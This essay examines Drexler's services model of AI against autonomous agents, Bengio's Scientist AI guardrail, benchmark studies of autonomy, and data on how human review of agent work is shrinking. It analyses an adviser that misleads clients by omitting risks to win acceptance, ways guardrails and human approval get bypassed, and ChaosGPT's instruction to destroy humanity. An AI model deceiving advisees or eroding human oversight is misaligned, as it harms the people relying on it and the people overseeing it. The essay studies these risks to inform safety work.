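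Strategic decisions are a difficult case for this view, because a company or an army might gain a great deal from letting AI make them. Drexler conceded that the need for speed would often lead people to give up control of "tactical" actions such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thought quality mattered more than speed in strategy. American officials, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for very fast responses. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options to a person, and in an emergency a leader could choose among them quickly. Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

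Ngo described a company whose chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice or on how another AI carried it out. The company would have no reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

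Chief executives are unlikely to abolish their own jobs, but a board of directors may abolish them. Drexler allowed for this when he wrote that senior people would keep their authority unless others forced them out, perhaps because more powerful people had stopped trusting them. The board could still approve the company's strategy once a year, which would keep people in control of the overall direction but let the AI act for much longer between approvals.

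Keeping the final choice also does little good if the adviser manipulates it. Drexler's remedy can be written as a formula. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that a client accepts advice *a*, *R*(*a*) the result if they follow it, and *R*₀ the result if they don't. The expected result of giving the advice is

\[
V(a) = q(a)\,R(a) + \big(1-q(a)\big)\,R_0
\]

Suppose that an honest description of the best plan has a 50% chance of acceptance and the plan is worth 100 if followed. A worse plan is worth 80, but the adviser can raise its chance of acceptance to 90% by leaving out the risks. If rejection is worth nothing, the honest advice scores 50 and the misleading advice scores 72, so a system that maximises *V* will mislead the client. Drexler proposed that developers instead have the system maximise *R*(*a*), the result assuming the client follows the advice. The best plan then scores 100 and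 the worse plan 80, and the system gains nothing by making either more persuasive.

This removes one reason for an adviser to deceive people, but it doesn't address Armstrong's worry about planning tools, because a plan to run the AI as an agent could still have the highest *R*. Drexler acknowledged that avoiding harmful plans would depend on how good the options were and how well they were assessed. He also warned that if developers compete for customers, the most popular advisers may be those that give appealing advice rather than good advice.

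In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised a different problem, asking what would stop someone from assembling an AGI agent from services as soon as the services were good enough. Drexler's model includes strategic planners, and someone in a hurry could remove the part of a planner that makes its plans suitable for human review and send the plans straight to machines. Drexler hoped that responsible people would have time to prepare strong defences before any such agent appeared, but Wei Dai saw no reason to expect that they would.

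Shah replied that, on Drexler's view, there would be little reason to build an AGI agent because it would do little that services could not. Shah disagreed with that view. Wei Dai then asked why Drexler discussed special defences against AGI agents at such length if they were no more capable than services. One possible answer was that agents would come later, because existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods and there was no clear way to extend them to long-term planning. Shah found this plausible but granted that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

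In the chapter on incentives, Drexler had already conceded part of Wei Dai's point. Advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build, and he thought someone would probably build them "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to realise the dream of AGI. His claim of "no compelling value" was thus about what customers, companies and armies need, not a prediction that nobody would build an AGI agent.

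### Curing cancer in parts that people can check

Drexler tested his view on an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, build robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world, or kidnap people for experiments. To prevent this, its designers would apparently have to give it a complete account of human welfare.

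Drexler replied that medical research is naturally organised as many tasks rather than one. Researchers develop laboratory techniques, run experiments and model biological systems. Others manage projects, distribute money and treat patients, while regulators, reviewers and legislatures oversee the work. Separate AI systems could take over or assist with each of these jobs. One might run experiments in a particular laboratory while another writes up the results.

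People would keep control of major spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment. The law already requires oversight in much of this work, so a company could not skip it to save time. AI could make that oversight easier by describing how a research proposal would affect people and predicting which parts they would object to. Reviewers could then concentrate on those parts.

In McCluskey's account of the proposal, people, with a lot of help from AI, would divide the goal of curing cancer into narrower goals. They would check whether each was compatible with human welfare and reject any that was too hard to evaluate. Without these checks, a system might misjudge what people would approve of and choose a "cure" such as freezing patients or copying their minds into computers. *Drexler on AI Risk* estimates that the checks would delay a cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months"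 compared with an AGI agent. McCluskey expected most people to accept the delay. He could not think of a realistic case in which it would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but he found the cancer example unsettlingly close to one.

How much the delay matters to a company depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose two companies are developing the same drug, and the first to finish will get the patent. If the careful company is a year ahead, it can spend three months checking its work and still win. If it is only six weeks ahead, it will lose the patent by doing the same checks. A company without rivals loses three months of sales, which may be worth it to avoid a disaster.

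Skipping the checks gives less of an advantage if later stages take a fixed amount of time. Doctors may need to follow patients for years to learn whether a tumour returns, whatever system designed the drug, and reviewers can do some of their checking during that period. The incentive to skip checks is stronger in fields where a company can use a result immediately, such as software or finance.

Someone might also skip the checks for humanitarian reasons. If a cure would save 5,000 lives a day, a three-month delay would lead to about 450,000 deaths. But if the agent had a 1% chance of causing an accident that killed 100 million people, using it would lead to a million expected deaths, more than the delay. A researcher who put the risk at 0.1% would expect 100,000 deaths and see the checks as the greater danger. People who are confident that their agent is safe may therefore feel moral pressure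 to use it.

Drexler's approach causes delay, and it may also rule out some of the best treatments if reviewers reject every plan that is too hard to evaluate. A rival that accepted such plans might then produce a better drug, and produce it sooner. Laboratory tests and clinical trials would reduce this disadvantage, because people can sometimes learn whether a treatment works without understanding how the AI designed it.

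### Which developers would be tempted

McCluskey compared the choice to an earlier one in nanotechnology. Drexler originally described nanotechnology in terms of self-replicating machines, but later recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself. McCluskey thought most nanotechnology developers would clearly prefer the factories, which were safer and had few disadvantages. He was less sure about AI developers because it was harder to tell whether AGI agents would have advantages over services.

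He expected the temptation to build an AGI agent to vary with a developer's position. If the first organisation to reach human-level AI was like Google or OpenAI, services would probably bring progress as fast as it wanted, and moderate concern about the risks would be enough to keep it from trying something more dangerous. A poorly funded startup or a lone programmer might be more willing to gamble on an agent. This is plausible, since a struggling developer may have no other chance of catching up, while a leading company can do well without taking the risk.

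It also means that safety depends on who can afford to build powerful AI. McCluskey would have been more confident if human-level AI required expensive hardware. But Drexler had estimated that existing supercomputers had about as much raw computing power as a human brain, so a wider range of developers might be able to build it. McCluskey hoped that human-level AI would need too many components for a small group to manage, and that large organisations would restrict access to their strategic planners. He thought the assumption that responsible organisations would be well ahead was one of the weakest parts of Drexler's case. *Drexler on AI Risk* suggests that experts should treat it as an alarm if developers ever have to give their systems broad goals to compete.

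In his 2022 essay, McCluskey used the growing pizza company to consider why an owner might stop keeping goals narrow. While the owner manages the company, he can limit how much staff spend on long-term projects. Once he is an investor in many companies, he no longer tries very hard to limit this, although no rival forces him to stop. McCluskey concluded that the cost of human supervision would tempt people to make advanced AI more agent-like. He also saw the comparison as some weak evidence that they would leave the riskiest steps until AI had already exceeded human ability.

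McCluskey thought high-frequency trading was less likely to require broad goals. People are too slow to approve each trade, but developers can make all the strategic decisions and finish training the program before it starts trading. They can design it to respond only to patterns in numbers, or even to consider only the next number it will produce. A separate process can then improve the program. McCluskey expected that these methods would usually bring the same benefits as telling an AI to maximise returns over a long period.

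A trader might still prefer to give an AI money and tell it to make more. McCluskey would not have trusted a human-level AI to do this, because it might not distinguish an investment that could fail gracefully from one that would collapse like Bernard Madoff's fraud. He admitted that he would probably have handed over the money himself when he had less experience. A safer system can therefore lose customers who don't recognise the difference in risk, even if it offers the same returns.

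McCluskey found the example of chess less reassuring. People who played alongside chess programs eventually became a liability because of their mistakes, and he took this as evidence that services under human control would be only temporary, though they could give people more time. He worried that something similar would happen when people supervised an AI's values. If they often made mistakes about individual decisions, they would face pressure to hand those decisions to an AI that seemed to share human values, even if it didn't.

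He guessed that human-level services would arrive between a few months and a decade before human-level AGI became broadly agent-like, if the leading developers were reasonably responsible. Ten years might be enough to build the defences Drexler had in mind, but a few months almost certainly would not.

### What language models changed

Drexler's report appeared about a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

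Foundation models support Ngo's expectation that sharing the same abilities across many tasks would be efficient. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems and that a single general technology could provide many distinct services. He still thought his framework described AI development well. Companies were adapting general models to particular roles through further training and written instructions, and a model with broad abilities could perform a narrow task.

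Drexler conceded more about agents. In the 2019 report, he had argued that developers would find it harder to build one agent with every ability than to build separate services. He now wrote that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and he considered their development likely. He also noted that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate a dangerous one, even if the model had no goals of its own.

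Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more useful or safer than a collection of task-focused systems. He listed inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and "bragging rights" as poor reasons to build such an agent.

These views are consistent because a project can become more likely when its cost falls, even if its benefits stay small. Suppose an AGI agent would earn its developer only $1 million more than services would. Nobody would spend an extra $1 billion to build it for profit. If language models reduced the extra cost to $100,000, many companies would find it worthwhile, and some hobbyists could afford it for the prestige alone. Cheap agents would make Drexler's argument about incentives much less reassuring, even if he was right that society as a whole didn't need them.

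One reader of the 2023 update also questioned whether the benefits of agents were small. Services might supply everything the productive economy needs, but someone who just wants more money could place enormous value on an agent that makes it any way it can, with little supervision. Such an agent might only take money from other people, adding nothing to the economy, but its owner would still have a strong reason to use it.

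Drexler wanted services to check one another, and he wrote that diversity was essential for those checks to be independent. Language models raise a further problem here, because if a company uses one copy of a model to propose a plan and another to criticise it, both may overlook the same fault. In an online debate about Drexler's predictions, one participant argued that the many copies of GPT-4 had nearly the same values and the same memories, so they were closer to one entity than to a diverse collection of services. Another replied that a copy's values partly depended on its instructions, and that companies might still have reasons to specialise their models.

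### A system that explains without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed another alternative to agents. Their design, called Scientist AI, would have a very broad understanding of the world but no goals in it, whereas Drexler had tried to limit the tasks that each system performs. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero the same year to develop the idea.

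The design has two main components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. When several theories fit the data, the system should not simply choose the most likely one and answer as if it were certain. It should give each theory a weight and combine their predictions. For a question about whether an action *a* would cause harm, given data *D*, the calculation is

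\[
P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)
\]

where *T* ranges over the theories. Suppose that a theory with a probability of 90% implies a 0.1% chance that a new chemical process will cause an explosion. A rival theory with a probability of 10% implies a 20% chance. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.1%. The combined estimate is about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the theory that is probably wrong.

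Bengio and his co-authors suggested that such a system could help researchers make discoveries, including about how to build advanced AI safely. It would compete with agents by giving scientists much of what they want from AI. People would still have to carry out the experiments, so a laboratory in a close race would have the same incentive as before to automate them.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an agent built by someone else. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was above a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, it would block the chemical process in the example. This software check could be much faster than human approval, which would address the delay that tempts firms to stop requiring that approval, although each check would still take some time and computing power.

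A guardrail can reduce the risks of agents without making them less attractive, and could even increase demand for them by making them safer to use. But it would have to predict an action's consequences well enough to detect the dangers, and its designers would have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. If a process would cause an explosion but the world model never generated the theory that predicts it, the combined risk estimate would stay low and the guardrail would let the process go ahead.

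The old objection to tool AI applies to this design too. If someone added Tallinn's outer program to a Scientist AI, the Scientist AI would still have no goals, but the complete system would be an agent. The Scientist AI's developers could block requests for the best way to achieve a goal, or restrict who may make them. Those safeguards would work only while the developers controlled access to the model, and a competitor with a similar model could choose not to use such safeguards.

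## Controlled comparisons of systems with and without autonomy

One way to test Branwen's claim that agents give better answers is to give one model the same task twice and let it choose its own steps only the second time. Ideally, both runs would have the same information and budget. Most published comparisons also change the information, the budget, or both, which makes the benefit of autonomy look larger or smaller than it is.

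### The same model with and without software tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Developers often run a model on it twice. The model first reasons and answers directly, then does a separate run in which it can use software such as a search engine and a code interpreter, and decides what to look up or calculate before answering. R&D World (2026) collected pairs of results from such runs for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a pair that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own model.

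| Model | Without software tools | With software tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

All five models did better with the software, and the three that scored highest without it gained least. Mythos Preview got about 200 more answers right. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online extract from Anthropic's report on that model, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, using up to 3 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in total. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for copied answers. The scores don't come with prices, but a run with tools could cost far more than a direct answer because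 the token allowance is so large.

A search engine also gives the model facts it didn't have. A person could have supplied the same pages, so the gain combines the value of the extra information with the value of letting the model choose what to look for. By Karnofsky's test, the system is still a tool in the most important respect, because it shows its answer to a person and does nothing further.

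*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without autonomy, with no internet access. It tested how well eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could predict developments in research, such as which of four new papers would attract the most citations. The benchmark has more than 30,000 questions. A model either answered from the question alone or worked as an agent, exchanging up to 50 messages with a computer that held older data. Working as agents raised the models' average accuracy from near zero to about two-thirds on questions about what professors would work on next, and by about 10 percentage points on citations, but hardly changed it on conference awards. On questions about benchmark scores, the models were already close to the maximum without help. The agents often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as models answering directly.

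However, the models that answered directly never saw the folder. Guessing a professor's next paper is hard without a list of the previous ones, so much of the largest gain may come from access to the data. The agents also made poor use of much of their freedom. Ye and colleagues had another model review 1,759 of the runs, and in 29% of them the agent had used up its messages without finishing. In more than half of those, it had been repeating itself without making progress.

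Access to software can also make a model worse. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), models given a chemistry simulator correctly answered some multiple-choice questions they had previously missed, but missed others they had previously answered correctly. Even where the simulator produced little output to read, GPT-5.2 lost half of its earlier correct answers, while Claude Sonnet lost 9%. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) found that most models wrote worse chip-design code when they had to find the relevant files with Linux commands and submit their work by editing them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents that work with images often scored about the same with their tools switched off.

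The effect of giving a model tools depends partly on the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tools from two harnesses while keeping the models and tasks the same. Accuracy fell in three of four cases with one harness and rose in three of four with the other. In one case where it rose, the model Kimi attempted 30 competition mathematics problems four times each, and got 104 of the 120 attempts right with tools and 116 without them. But it solved every problem at least once with tools, and solved no more than 29 reliably without them. The version without tools was better for a user who needs a dependable answer, while someone who could check several attempts might prefer the version with tools.

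### Spending the same amount

If an agent costs ten times as much as a direct answer, it is fair to compare it with ten direct answers. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three methods on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with a budget of $2 per problem. The first method repeatedly asked the model for a complete program, with no memory of earlier attempts. The second gave the whole budget to an agent that could write, run and debug code in a terminal. The third divided the budget among three separate agent runs. Repeated direct answers solved more problems than either agent method at every level of spending, on both easy and hard problems.

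Their explanation uses a simple calculation. If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *C* pays for *C*/*c* attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

\[
1-(1-p)^{C/c}
\]

For a large enough budget, the best method is the one with the highest value of \(-\ln(1-p)/c\), where \(p\) is the chance that a single try succeeds and \(c\) is its cost. Suppose a direct answer costs 10 cents and is right 20% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and is right 60% of the time. A budget of $2 buys either twenty direct answers, with a 99% chance that at least one is right, or two agent runs, with an 84% chance.

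This works because Codeforces has an automatic judge that identifies the correct program. Someone who received twenty different legal opinions would still have to work out which to believe. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but a model that lacks the key idea may fail all twenty times. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 that were about a year old at the time. They expected agents to keep their advantage in ordinary software engineering, where a model has to explore files and run tests to work out what to write.

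Several other studies compare one model working alone with a group of models that exchange messages. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two using the same number of "thinking tokens", the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. It tested four models and five ways of organising a group on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 thinking tokens, a single model was right 39.0% of the time on average, against 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for a chain of workers. With only 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, the debate scored 37.0% and the single model 29.0%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best method or statistically tied with it. Tran and Kiela point out that a message can contain no more information about the answer than its sender had, so passing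 messages along can lose information but not add any. Groups can still match a single model when the material is so long or confusing that the single model uses it badly.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine such studies. Groups of models beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the lone model could also make several attempts. In one of the nine studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, and a simple vote among five models' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. Debate among the five then lowered accuracy to 71.5%, despite using extra computation.

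Models that debate each other have no more power to act than a model that answers alone, so these studies are only indirect evidence about autonomy. They do show that a system with more steps can score higher merely because it uses more computation.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% in another, at a cost of $18,817.

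The second score came from a harness that let Astra remember more, not one that gave it more freedom. In both runs, Astra had the same goals and chose each move without anyone's approval. In the Standard harness, it carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories so that it could continue from them. A player who has to reconstruct a plan from notes before every move will do worse than one who remembers it, and will spend more time and money.

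The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing the same setting in both harnesses still leaves a large gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning turned off in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same kind of change had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. A footnote disclosed the changed settings for Astra,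 but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

A test of autonomy would need a third run, in which Astra only recommended moves and a person pressed the keys. If the person always followed the advice, the score should be about the same, but the game would take much longer. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to interact with the game, but a person could do that for the AI.

Harnesses matter less for some models than others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran models on 642 programming tasks in three different harnesses. GLM-5.3's scores stayed within a point of each other, while Inkling's differed by as much as 7.5 points. That gap is larger than Mythos 5's gain from software tools on Humanity's Last Exam and nearly as large as the gains of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. A comparison between a model and an agent therefore partly measures the quality of the agent's software.

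### When a person in the loop helps

Other experiments keep the AI the same and add a person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

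Whether teams of people and AI did better than either alone depended on which was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the team beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but that adding a person lowered performance when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one judgment task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. An employer who gave staff this AI would raise accuracy by 14 percentage points, and letting the AI decide alone would add another 4.

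The kind of task mattered too. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), teams tended to fall short in decisions but showed promise in creative work. A person choosing between two answers can easily override the better one, whereas a writer can keep a good paragraph from the AI and rewrite a bad one. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), people can reduce a stronger system's performance by accepting a wrong recommendation because the system seems authoritative, rejecting a right one because they don't understand it, or ceasing to pay attention after a long run of accurate results.

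Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis predated chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The AI outperformed people mainly at making decisions, and the two were about equal at creating things. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which fits Drexler's proposal to keep people for the parts where their judgment adds most. But the analysis can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers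 and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Individual trials often don't test AI working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on software they knew well when they could use AI tools from early 2025. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams of people who used AI performed best. Employers can use these trials to judge whether AI helped the staff, but the results don't show developers whether the staff would improve an AI that could do the job without them.

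The two meta-analyses give developers a reason to remove the approval step when their system already makes better decisions than its human approvers. But they measure average performance, and a firm may keep an approver mainly to prevent a rare disaster. If a system makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 decisions, an experiment with 500 decisions has a 95% chance of containing no such mistake, in which case the results would show only that the approver lowers average performance.

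### Scientific systems that only predict

Some very successful scientific AI does not act at all. Ye and colleagues call accurate protein-structure prediction a canonical example of machine learning in scientific discovery, and cite AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each part of the structure. A biologist then decides what to do with the prediction. AlphaFold is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, and its goal is very narrow.

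It also weakens Yudkowsky's objection that biologists could not check such predictions by inspection, because laboratories can determine the shapes of some proteins experimentally and compare them with the predictions. If enough predictions match, researchers have a reason to trust those they have not checked, at least for similar proteins.

Protein folding suits this approach unusually well. The input and output always have the same form, and decades of laboratory work had produced a large collection of known structures for AlphaFold to learn from. No comparable collection of correct answers exists for running a research programme. Scientists could still have a use for agents, since an agent that designs drugs could call on AlphaFold at one step and order a laboratory test at the next. But AlphaFold's success shows that a system can be extremely valuable to science without choosing any actions,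 which counts against the strong version of Branwen's claim that agents eventually win at every hard task.

### Tasks that end

All of these experiments used tasks with a definite end. Agents stopped after at most 50 messages in *Proof of Time*, after spending $2 in the Codeforces experiment, and after less than an hour in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. ARC Prize describes the goals in its games as "closed-ended". The results can therefore show that freedom to choose steps improves performance on a bounded task, and it probably does when a model has to find information or test its work. Drexler's services have the same freedom. A high score on such a task is not evidence that an agent would do better with broader or longer-lasting goals.

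To measure how a broader goal affects an AI's performance, an experimenter would have to vary only the goal. For example, two copies of a model could each run a group of similar online shops for a year, with equal budgets, software and memory. In one group, a manager would assign the AI one job at a time, such as setting next week's prices or answering a complaint. In the other, the AI would be told only to make as much money as possible over the year. The experimenter would compare profits after deducting the manager's wages, and would also have to count losses to customers and suppliers, since an AI could raise profits by cheating them. Even if the second group clearly earned more, the reason could be either the AI's broader goal or the fact that it never had to wait for instructions. To separate the two, the experimenter would need a third group, in which another AI assigned jobs one at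 a time, as fast as the first could finish them.

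## What companies built and customers bought

OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest language model at the time, in March 2023. Within weeks, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that ran the model in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 divided it into tasks. The program carried out the tasks one by one, searching the web, saving notes, and repeatedly prompting GPT-4 for the next step. Tallinn had described much the same outer program to Karnofsky in 2011. AutoGPT rose to number one on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a venture capitalist had GPT-4 write a similar program.

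Some users proposed very broad goals for AutoGPT. One enthusiast suggested telling it to end world hunger, and somebody else set up a version called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. Nothing came of either. AutoGPT lost track of its tasks, repeated itself and left work unfinished. The favourable reports were mostly about market research that GPT-4 could nearly have done without the loop. McCluskey had thought that giving a capable system broad goals might be much like writing a prompt. Users could indeed give AutoGPT such goals that easily, but it wasn't capable of pursuing them.

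The products that followed had more modest purposes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. Companies had launched 24 of them, or given them major agent features, in the previous two years. They include coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and computer-use agents, which operate a web browser, computer or phone by clicking and typing as a person would. Companies most often advertise the 30 products for researching and summarising information, for automating routine work in departments such as sales and personnel, and for filling in forms, ordering and booking.

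Coding agents spread fastest. They came into wide use only in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 22% and 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects it examined had adopted them by February 2026.

### How much freedom users allow

The Index grades autonomy on five levels, according to what the user does. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 4 the user only approves it, and at level 5 only watches. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they wait for the user's next message after each round of work. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. After sending a request to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, users cannot easily steer it until it finishes. Business customers set up their workflow agents by hand, but many of these agents then run without human involvement, starting whenever an email arrives or a database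 changes.

Companies that kept an approval step often required it only for risky actions. Four of the agents asked for permission before steps such as logging in or paying, and otherwise proceeded alone. In the accounting example, a similar division of labour saved most of the time. Four other agents had no documented way for the user to stop them.

The Index's researchers ran no tests and worked from public documents and demonstrations, so its levels describe what a product permits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a better idea of what customers do with that permission. The company measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes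 in early January 2026. The imaginary forty-minute repair would therefore have been among the longest few turns in a thousand.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

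Karnofsky anticipated in 2011 that experience might lead operators to skip some reviews. But the figures don't establish that experience alone makes people more trusting, because the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it, and beginners may not yet have found the setting. Watching is a weaker safeguard than approval, because it works only if the user is paying attention and the agent's mistake can still be undone.

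Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that its models had taken through software built by other companies, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% for the most complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations for the difference is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and one would expect the same from Branwen's argument.

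These percentages are rough because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed the results later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where agents act often and tests catch many errors, so the percentages may differ in other industries.

Businesses wanted to hand over whole tasks. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses of its models through other software as automation, compared with about half of uses of its own chat application. A person may still be involved in most actions. For example, a manager can have a model write an entire report and then read it before sending it.

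### Adoption and its limits

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves, so a chatbot that only answers questions would not count.

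Agent use within organisations was still patchy. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of survey respondents were scaling agents in information technology, the highest share of any department. The share was 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest. Of all respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, but only about 20% said the same of agents.

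The share of respondents who attributed any earnings to AI was 37%, about the same as the year before. The question covered all uses of AI, so the result doesn't show whether agents in particular were profitable. The share may have stayed flat because companies need longer to reorganise their work, or because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI, and agents tend to be expensive to run because they take many steps.

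Most respondents nevertheless expected their organisations to invest more. Large firms are evidently willing to expand their use of agents before they can show a profit from it. This supports the view that the pull toward agents is strong, but some of it may come from hopes of future savings or a wish to keep up with competitors, and either could fade if earnings stay flat.

### More code than people can review

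The best evidence on whether agents displace people from the approval step comes from software development. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests made at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in completed pull requests.

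They reached the target after ten months. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. Some of this increase would have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with others in the same month, they arrived at a more cautious estimate, attributing a 46% increase to its use. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what engineers could spend on coding agents.

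The number of pull requests company-wide more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also looked less closely. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote no more reviews with comments each month than before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

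People still reviewed pull requests, but a smaller share of them. If a team's pull requests increase from 1,000 a month to 3,100, and the reviewed share falls as it did here, people review about 2,100 of them, up from 890, but the number that no colleague reviews rises from 110 to almost 1,000. Without deciding to abolish the approval step, the company hired or assigned too few reviewers for the extra work and let software cover the rest. This is one way the bottleneck can take people out of the process even when nobody intends it.

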